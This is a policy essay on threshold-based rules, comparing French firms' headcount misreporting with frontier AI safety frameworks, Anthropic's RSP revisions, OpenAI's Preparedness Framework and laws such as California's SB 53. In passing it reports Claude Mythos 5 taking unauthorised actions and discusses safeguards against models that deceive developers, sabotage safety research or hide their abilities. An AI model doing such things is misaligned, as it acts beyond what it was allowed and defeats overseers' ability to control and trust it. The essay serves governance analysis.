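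Much of the spike in French firms reporting 49 employees seems to come from firms understating their headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike disappeared. Firms of all sizes often misstated their headcount, but the share that understated it jumped from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Understating by one employee became more common among firms with 50 employees, by two among firms with 51, and so on, which careless bookkeeping wouldn't explain.

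The headcount on the tax form doesn't affect a firm's tax, and hardly anyone checks it, whereas errors in payroll declarations can bring heavy fines. Yet the tax figure is often the only public information about a firm's size, so trade unions have to rely on it to find firms that ought to have a works council. The share of firms that had a works council, or had at least tried to elect one, rose from around 25% to 60% once the headcount on the tax form passed 49.

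Garicano and colleagues also checked their results against payroll data. The jump at 50 was less clear there, but their estimates were similar because they depend mainly on there being fewer firms at all sizes above 50. Askenazy and colleagues object that such studies assume firms above the threshold carry out the duties.

More recent figures also suggest a small real effect. *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a study for the French government's policy institute, counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees and only 537 with 50 in the 2018 tax returns, but found no marked cluster of firms at 49 in payroll data. It found slightly more firms than expected between 30 and 50 employees, and those firms grew a little more slowly. That estimate assumes that firm sizes would otherwise follow the regular pattern, and they may not.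 Still, so modest an effect is hard to reconcile with a loss of 3.4% of GDP.

### Stopping below a compute line

Because developers control how much compute they use, a compute threshold could produce the same kind of bunching. The amount of bunching depends on *F*/*m*, where *F* is the cost of the duties above the line and *m* is the net gain from each extra 1% of compute. If the duties cost $5 million and each extra 1% brings in $1.4 million after the cost of the compute, a developer earns more by staying just below the line than by exceeding it by less than about 3.6%. If the duties cost $100 million, that figure rises to roughly 71%.

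A company whose training runs grow fourfold every year would pass through the narrower zone in about nine days. Companies at the frontier therefore have little reason to limit their training runs to avoid a duty that costs little to meet. A smaller developer has more reason to do so if its budget would take it just above the line.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that some developers might train only up to the threshold, leaving their models more error-prone and biased than if they had been fully trained. This is conjecture, since they name no model whose training a developer limited because of a threshold. The prediction is plausible but hard to test, because most leading developers no longer publish their compute, and a few dozen models near a threshold provide much weaker evidence than data on 200,000 manufacturers.

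Low training compute doesn't show that a developer was trying to stay under a threshold. The main training run of the Chinese model GLM-5 ended well short of the European threshold. A company trying to use as much compute as it could without taking on new duties would probably have stopped closer, and saving money is enough to explain a smaller run. Compute totals might also cluster at round numbers for unrelated reasons, as incomes in Pakistan did. If the European Commission moved its threshold and a cluster of models moved with it, that would be much better evidence that developers were responding to the threshold.

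### Declaring that a model has crossed a capability line

The consequences of a capability threshold usually depend on the developer's own finding about its model, much as the requirement for French works councils depended on the headcount that firms declared. If the consequences are very burdensome, staff face pressure to test the model less thoroughly and to interpret unclear results as falling below the threshold.

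Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of its policy, felt pressure to find that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes a similar pressure to conclude that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds for weapons and AI research within two years, and Karnofsky thought the public would benefit little if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one. In the formula, *F* was perhaps years of lost development, so almost any model would have been worth more to Anthropic just below the threshold than above it.

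In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund restate this as an ordinary incentive. Reaching a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk. The old policy also had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Williams and Freund think using the clause would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that a model added little to the existing risk when it added a lot.

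The critics who replied to Karnofsky mostly attacked the broken promise and did not address the claim about distorted judgement. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The same critic had told them that protecting the weights from state-backed hackers was impossible and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. A later comment compared the change to a website promising never to share private messages and rewriting its privacy policy a week later.

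These complaints are also relevant to the distortion. If the security goal was never realistic, Anthropic created the pressure itself by promising something it couldn't deliver. And a company that reduces the consequences of crossing a threshold as the crossing becomes likely no longer needs to deny it. Karnofsky replies that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that the old requirements were harming the company's work every day. He and the critics could both be right.

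The evidence that the policy distorted judgement is still one insider's account. He wanted the change, so some caution is in order, though the admission hardly flatters his employer. He doesn't identify any finding that was wrong, and Williams and Freund add no separate evidence. Companies have also acted on unwelcome results, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. In both cases the necessary safeguards were within reach, which is where Karnofsky's account would predict more candour, but two cases can't establish that. (A dangerous ability can also be good publicity for a model.)

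The French researchers could show that firms misreported deliberately because the errors jumped exactly where they became useful to the firms. Someone could look for the same pattern in AI by comparing companies' findings with those of outside panels. If the companies were more lenient only near the most burdensome thresholds, that would suggest the consequences had affected their judgement, whereas evenly spread disagreements would more likely reflect ordinary uncertainty. Because there are so few frontier models each year, gathering enough comparisons could take a long time.

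### Smaller steps

In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the legal scholar Adam Kolber objects to large jumps in legal consequences for reasons of fairness as well as incentives. A driver who is slightly less careful than the law requires may owe millions after an accident, while one who is slightly more careful owes nothing. Kolber calls a law smooth if a small change in conduct leads to a small change in the consequence, and bumpy if it can lead to a huge one. Courts could make negligence law smoother by awarding damages that rise with the degree of carelessness.

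The imaginary employment law could also phase in its €20,000 of duties, adding €5,000 at each of 50, 53, 56 and 59 employees instead of the full amount at 50. The firm that earns €5,000 from each new worker would then never lose money by hiring one, though it would still bear the full €20,000 once it had 59 employees.

In 2008, Pakistan gave wage earners a choice between the old tax schedule and one without notches, in which a higher rate applied only to further income. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching disappeared where notches had been removed. At the points where only the rate on further income rose, any bunching was too small to distinguish from chance. This is fairly good evidence that the jump in tax had caused the bunching, since the same kind of taxpayer stopped bunching once the jump was gone.

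In the French estimates, however, most of the cost grew with each additional worker, and smaller steps would not remove that part.

Graduated duties are also harder to apply than a single threshold. A firm with 200 employees doesn't need an exact count to know that it has more than 50, but every firm would need one if duties rose with each employee. Similarly, a developer whose model is obviously far above a single capability line doesn't have to establish how far. If its duties rose with every point on a test, it would have to defend its exact score, and capability tests are seldom accurate enough for that. However, a mistake about a small step does less damage than a mistake about a large one. A few steps are probably a better compromise for AI than either a single line or a continuous scale.

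Some duties are easy to divide in this way. A developer can give access to more customers in stages, report more often as a model's scores rise, or widen the range of requests that its classifiers block. Publishing the weights is harder to divide into stages, because they are either public or not. A second threshold can also create its own notch. For example, California's $500 million revenue test gives a developer just below the line a reason to delay a sale that would take it over.

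In 2020, France began delaying many of the duties until a firm has been at or above the threshold for five consecutive years. A full calendar year below it restarts the count. In the tax returns that Mikayelyan and colleagues studied, for every 100 firms with 48 or 49 employees, there were 39 with 50 or 51 in 2016 and 52 in 2022. The researchers think the delay may have made employers less worried about declaring their true size. But nearly half the increase came before the rule took effect, and the payroll data show no change from it so far. For AI, a delay of this length would defeat the purpose of a threshold, since most models are obsolete long before they are five years old.

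### Lower stakes and outside measurement

Karnofsky would make less depend on each finding. He thinks targets work best when they are "ambitious but achievable", just as he runs faster when he tries for a personal record than for a world record. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly because everyone knew that leadership had publicly committed to a goal and would be annoyed if staff missed it. He also expects honest reports about risk to be easier to write when no conclusion would force the company to stop.

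Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable is unlikely to have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. On balance, they still prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that the company wouldn't keep. Their reasoning is persuasive for a requirement that nobody can meet, but weaker for one that is merely expensive, because Anthropic built its strongest classifiers under a requirement of that kind.

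Outside measurement deals with the pressure more directly, because the company that bears the burden of a finding no longer makes it. In France, payroll records revealed what the tax forms had hidden. Records from companies that rent out chips could serve the same purpose for compute. In Pakistan, where employers report most wages to the tax authority, Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two thirds of wage earners' response to the notches was a real change in earnings, not just in reporting.

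Economists usually count a real response to a threshold, such as people working less or firms staying small, as a loss, but a real response may be the purpose of a capability threshold. A developer that leaves dangerous virology out of its training data to stay below a weapons threshold has made its model safer, while one that stops a training run just below a compute threshold has not necessarily done so.

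Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports only when the model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant amount from the public version. Williams and Freund write that until then, the company will be "grading its own homework". They suggest that it commit to working with independent reviewers, which would encourage suitable organisations to form.

Karnofsky gives several reasons for going slowly. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and Anthropic would find it hard to rebut an unfair verdict publicly without revealing more of that information. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. Anthropic is nonetheless arranging reviews before its policy requires them. Karnofsky thinks the requirement should ideally start at a lower capability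 level, and says the threshold is so high partly because staff ran short of time.

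## How company frameworks moved from fixed tests to reasoned judgement

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes. Some stopped the policy from applying to harmless models, some extended it to dangers it would have missed, and some only reduced what it required of the company.

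| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Corrects over-inclusion |
| | New threshold for AI research | Corrects under-inclusion |
| | A reasoned case replaces tests chosen in advance | Could correct either error, but is harder to check |
| | The 6× buffer goes | Loosens |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Corrects under-inclusion |
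| | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance goes | Loosens |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosens; Anthropic considers the old requirement excessive |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The implied pause and the lists of future safeguards go | Loosens |
| | New category for sabotage by AI systems | Corrects under-inclusion |
| | The lower of two AI-research thresholds goes | Loosens |
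| 3.1 and 3.4, April and July 2026 | Narrower definition of the AI-research threshold | Corrects over-inclusion, by Anthropic's account |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on new weapons | Mixed |

### Fixed tests, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's framework had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Any model that reached it would automatically need stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that a model could reach this threshold without being dangerous enough to need them. Reaching it now led only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. The American aviation authority had similarly set the age limit for pilots at 60 because it had no better age to use.

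The 6× buffer was a safety margin measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic tested its models whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and the tests were supposed to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next test, which would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

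Nobody could predict what six times more compute would do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer and had relied on rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, because staff were improving their methods, and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of other rounds. Version 2.0 asked for informal estimates instead of a fixed buffer and allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three. Dropping the buffer may not have mattered much, because a margin that nobody can measure gives little protection. But the fixed deadline had let Anthropic discover that it was three days late, and a rule that asks only for an informal estimate is hard to breach.

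Before this version, Anthropic cleared models using tests it had specified in advance, with the board's approval. From October 2024, staff had to make an affirmative case, arguing from all the evidence that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic thought fixed tests could err in both directions. For example, a biology quiz written in 2023 might flag as dangerous a model that had only memorised textbooks, and miss one that was poor at quizzes but good at fixing failed experiments.

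The affirmative case was stricter in one respect, because it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release the model. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't make that case. But careful readers can disagree about whether such an argument succeeds, whereas an outsider can check a fixed test by rerunning it and comparing the scores.

Version 2.2 took effect in the month Anthropic first had to meet its ASL-3 security standard. It no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that novices were more likely to get help with weapons by tricking a model than by stealing its weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, before the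 standard applied.

### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

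Version 3.0 removed the general promise but kept the safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund describe the removal as a change of starting point. Anthropic's policy previously began with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones, and Anthropic adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company stops and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic gave up the commitment in anticipation of this situation, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

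Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need, an approach it now called "overly rigid". It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay development or release. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead and can't yet argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI-research threshold, which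 Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten.

| Version | What a model had to do to cross the AI-research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | Significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | Lower threshold: do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper threshold: dramatically speed up effective scaling |
| 3.0 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | The doubling refers to progress in overall AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
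| 3.4 | Progress has to speed up; preventing a slowdown is not enough |

The April clarification matters because the pace of progress may rise more slowly than researchers' productivity. Suppose the pace rises with the square root of research effort. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, progress speeds up by only 41%. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace. Readers who had taken version 3.0 to mean productivity would therefore have expected Anthropic to declare a crossing much sooner.

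Anthropic removed the lower threshold in version 3.0, two weeks after reporting that it was getting harder to be confident that its models remained below it. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work, but the timing still gives outsiders reason to be wary.

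In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, lowering the level of harm required but raising the level of capability. Version 3.0 had covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new wording covers weapons only as destructive as COVID-19, but the model has to replace a scarce specialist. Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift, might have met the old capability requirement, though perhaps not the harm requirement.

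### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each risk area. The second, from April 2025, kept only High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for dealing with them.

The sharper focus meant fewer thresholds in some areas. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, which have no High or Critical thresholds. It split its old category of model autonomy, keeping thresholds for AI that improves itself and moving autonomous replication to the research list. Anthropic had downgraded replication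 six months earlier. That both companies did so is some evidence that the original trigger was premature, though OpenAI had read Anthropic's policy and credited it with influencing other parts of the framework.

OpenAI now sets thresholds for a risk only if the risk meets five conditions, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the relevant ability. This condition makes sense for a fixed trigger, since a threshold is useless if nobody can test for it. But a danger can then go without a threshold because researchers don't yet understand it well enough.

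The second framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. This resembles the exception in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that AI might massively boost human hackers before it "automates" hacking as the High threshold requires. The critic also found it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse worked.

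The framework still required a halt to development at the Critical level, which is why OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026. Constantin reported that eleven days after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, which no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

So far, OpenAI's rewrite of its rules has changed its practice more than its published thresholds. The company still rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, though rewriting rules just as a model reaches them invites suspicion. It had also begun to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, as part of an approach meant to go beyond that framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

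Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models whenever effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped its own category for persuasion. These opposite moves suggest that the two companies don't share a method for deciding which risks deserve a threshold. By version 3.1 of Google's framework, its assessors could move the alert thresholds, so applying the framework depended more on their judgement.

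### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky argues for the new policy on the grounds that a binding commitment helps prevent bad decisions when a company has predicted the future well, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he warns that when predictions are poor, safety staff may spend their time complying with a requirement that is no longer useful, while everyone else tries to satisfy its wording and comes to resent safety work.

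Karnofsky's main example is the requirement to protect model weights from state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic could hardly meet without a pause. RAND, the research institute whose security levels the industry uses, considers its highest level currently impossible to reach. Karnofsky thinks some competitors would have seen such a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

He also says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known people would treat later revisions as dishonourable. This is an important objection to holding companies strictly to their word, because they may respond by promising very little. But a modest promise that a company keeps may be worth more to outsiders than an ambitious one it withdraws.

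Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. The loss of the pause commitment concerned them less than it did others, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new risk reports. They would also have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or a requirement that the board approve very capable models before release. Those seem like good suggestions, since checking whether a board has approved a release is much easier than checking whether an argument is strong.

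In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but insists that it still broke them. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic evidently hadn't read the policy. He also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who accuses Anthropic of using these commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider harder regulation.

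Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, accepted part of the criticism. He thought the company and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the early commitments sound so ironclad. He still considered version 3.0 an improvement, because choosing sensible, precise thresholds years in advance had proved extremely hard. By his account, staff could read early discussion of a similar policy from January 2025, which was 13 months before the public learned of the change.

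Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and argued that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. His worry applies even if Anthropic's staff are sincere, since people who judge each model only slightly riskier than the last may never find a natural point to stop.

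Few of the people Mowshowitz quotes wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, one of the company's harshest critics, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. The main disagreement is over how severe the consequences should be for a company that abandons such a promise, which determines how much people can trust the next one.

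### Lines their authors can move

Schauer calls a rule entrenched when people follow it even where it fails to serve its purpose. Constitutional lawyers use the word slightly differently, to mean that a rule is hard to change. The US Congress can repeal an ordinary law by majority vote, but a constitutional amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and the approval of three quarters of the states.

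Anthropic's policy is only lightly entrenched in this second sense. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

The main obstacle to changing a commitment is therefore the damage to the company's reputation. Suppose that breaking a commitment would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust among recruits, customers and officials. The company will keep the commitment if a pause costs $200 million, but has good reason to abandon it if a pause costs $5 billion. So outsiders can rely on the commitment when a pause is cheap, but they need it more when a pause is expensive.

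Mowshowitz similarly says that public anger enforced the old policy. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. That would make a bad threshold easier to fix, but it would also shrink the $1 billion, and therefore the range of cases in which a commitment holds.

The US Constitution has a compromise for a similar conflict of interest. Congress can raise its members' pay, but the rise takes effect only after the next House election. An AI company could likewise promise to apply a looser threshold only to models it starts training after the change. It could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't loosen a threshold to release a model that had just crossed it.

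*Crystals and Mud in Property Law* (Carol Rose, 1988) describes how property law swings between hard-edged rules ("crystals") and vague, discretionary ones ("mud"). Under early English mortgages, a borrower who missed the repayment date could lose his land even if he had repaid most of the debt. Courts began to let late borrowers recover their land, which was kinder but left lenders unsure when the land was finally theirs. The courts then created foreclosure, which set a last date for repayment, and in time that deadline softened too.

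Rose argues that a fixed rule, or "crystal", looks attractive to people making plans, while a judge who later has to apply it sees someone about to lose a farm over a small lapse. Similarly, a firm promise to pause seemed sensible for Anthropic in 2023, when the dangerous models were hypothetical, but much less so when keeping it might have meant stopping for years. Unlike the judges who softened mortgages, however, Anthropic was bound by the rule it could rewrite, and so stood to benefit from loosening it.

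Rose's account also suggests a swing back towards crystals, and there are some signs of one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. These limits are firmer than those Anthropic was willing to impose on itself alone. The proposal is consistent with the reasoning behind version 3.0, since a law would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

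### A delay that no threshold required

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. In the same passage, he calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

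No capability threshold required this delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had said in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it thought fit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company's previous pause, which stopped training of unreleased models for several weeks, followed two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

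| Slowdown in 2026 | Cause | Could outsiders have expected it? | What they could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | The model might have crossed a published threshold | Yes, if they believed the framework | Astra might be able to carry out the attacks the threshold describes |
| Anthropic's pause after the July incidents | Models had acted without authorisation | Perhaps, once the incidents were public | The company thought the incidents serious enough to stop some training |
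| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Its leaders decided to require a higher standard | No | Its leaders were willing to lose at least six weeks |

Readers of the LessWrong post quickly noticed a problem with the last of these. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle. Both comments are guesses, and an outsider would need the company's earlier training schedule to judge how much it had given up.

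Although OpenAI's slowdown could also have coincided with a convenient gap in its work, it came with a specific claim about what Astra could do, which the UK's AI Security Institute could later test. An outside tester has much less to check when a company decides to hold itself to a higher standard.

The two kinds of pause differ most when a company hasn't paused. If the company reliably pauses at a published threshold, outsiders can infer that it doesn't think any of its models has crossed that threshold. If pauses are discretionary, outsiders can infer almost nothing, and they can't tell what would cause the next pause or what would have to improve before it ended.

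Discretion let Anthropic act on a concern that its thresholds might have missed. A capability threshold is a poor guide to whether a company's security is good enough for a model it hasn't trained yet. Karnofsky could fairly cite the delay as an example of the flexibility he wanted. In February he had written that he didn't expect a policy like Anthropic's to make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic then slowed down on its own, though its policy didn't require it.

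The delay is a more direct test of a prediction Mowshowitz made in April. He expected Anthropic to press ahead almost regardless of the risk, and promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably costly enough for a company at the front of the field, but it is hard to call it an extended period.

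## Who applies the trigger and who can enforce it

A company that applies its own safety framework writes the rules, has to obey them and decides whether it has broken them. Legal writing about rules and standards usually assumes that a different body does each of these jobs.

English judges distrusted this arrangement as early as 1610. The London College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and it kept half of any such fine. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the college couldn't be both judge and party in the same case, an objection that didn't depend on its members being dishonest.

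Clear wording therefore constrains a company less in its own framework than it would in a statute. If Congress had ordered a halt at OpenAI's Critical level, OpenAI could have avoided it only by persuading legislators to change the text or a judge to read it generously. Under its own framework, OpenAI can change or interpret the text itself. Since January 2026, state law has begun to provide an outsider who can at least ask whether a company kept its commitments.

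### Two layers of thresholds

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it every year. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and a California Legislature analysis counts a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation.

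California's law uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must have a framework, but what a company has to do about a particular model depends on the capability thresholds it set for itself. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models, and one has promised to halt development at that level while the other has promised only to write a report. California can hold each company to its own promise, but it can't make the second one halt.

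New York, Illinois and the European Union use the same structure, with some differences in who checks and who punishes.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who writes the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Code of Practice requires measurable tiers |
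| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General and financial regulator | Attorney General | European Commission |

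New York's largest developers will have to follow their frameworks as well as publish them (Davis Polk, 2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to require clearer thresholds. The Illinois fines and dates come from Latham & Watkins (2026).

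The European Code is voluntary, and fines apply only to breaches of the AI Act itself, but signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model's risks, and publish summaries only where this helps to manage the risks. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it, so its officials don't have to accept the company's finding. None of the three states has given its officials that power.

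California had reasons for leaving so much to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that the companies hold much of the expertise and that governments that act too early may lock in bad policies. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

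A company may also change its framework. According to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks bills, a large developer must publish any material change within 30 days, with a short explanation. California can punish a company that departs from its framework, but a company that loosens the framework first has probably not broken the law, and the public may not learn of the change for a month.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

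OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence the model reached the threshold and was acting as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's new AI safety law. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project argued that a High rating for hacking triggered this requirement, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place.

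OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it combined High hacking skill with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests hadn't found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the new safety report had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

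OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. The Midas Project's better point was that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI had written it and could have clarified it before the release.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action over the allegation is known.

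OpenAI's legal problem arose because it declared the model High without waiting for proof. If it had waited, the Midas Project would have had no declared threshold crossing to build a case on. A law that attaches duties to a company's own finding can therefore discourage companies from making early, uncertain findings as a precaution, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The duties are small so far, and OpenAI still declared Astra Critical seven months later, so the discouragement can't have been very strong.

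### Does enforcement reward vague thresholds?

Suppose a company has breached its framework, and a court would be 90% likely to find the breach if the threshold was precise but only 20% likely if it was vague. These percentages are invented. The table assumes the court imposes the largest possible fine for one violation.

| Largest fine | Expected fine, precise text | Expected fine, vague text | Saving from vagueness |
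|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, as in SB 53 | $0.9 million | $0.2 million | $0.7 million |
| $10 million, as in an earlier draft | $9 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| $900 million, or 3% of $30 billion in turnover | $810 million | $180 million | $630 million |

A larger fine deters breaches more, but it also gives companies more reason to write their frameworks vaguely. At California's level, avoiding the fine hardly matters to a company with over $500 million in revenue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the bill's progress, according to a California Legislature analysis. The cut weakened both the deterrent and the incentive to be vague. The European approach of combining large fines with required measurable tiers is sensible because companies can't as easily protect themselves by writing less specific frameworks.

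A company can still promise less in precise terms. For example, a framework with a clear threshold that no model will reach for ten years would constrain it little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the minimum that SB 53 sets as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

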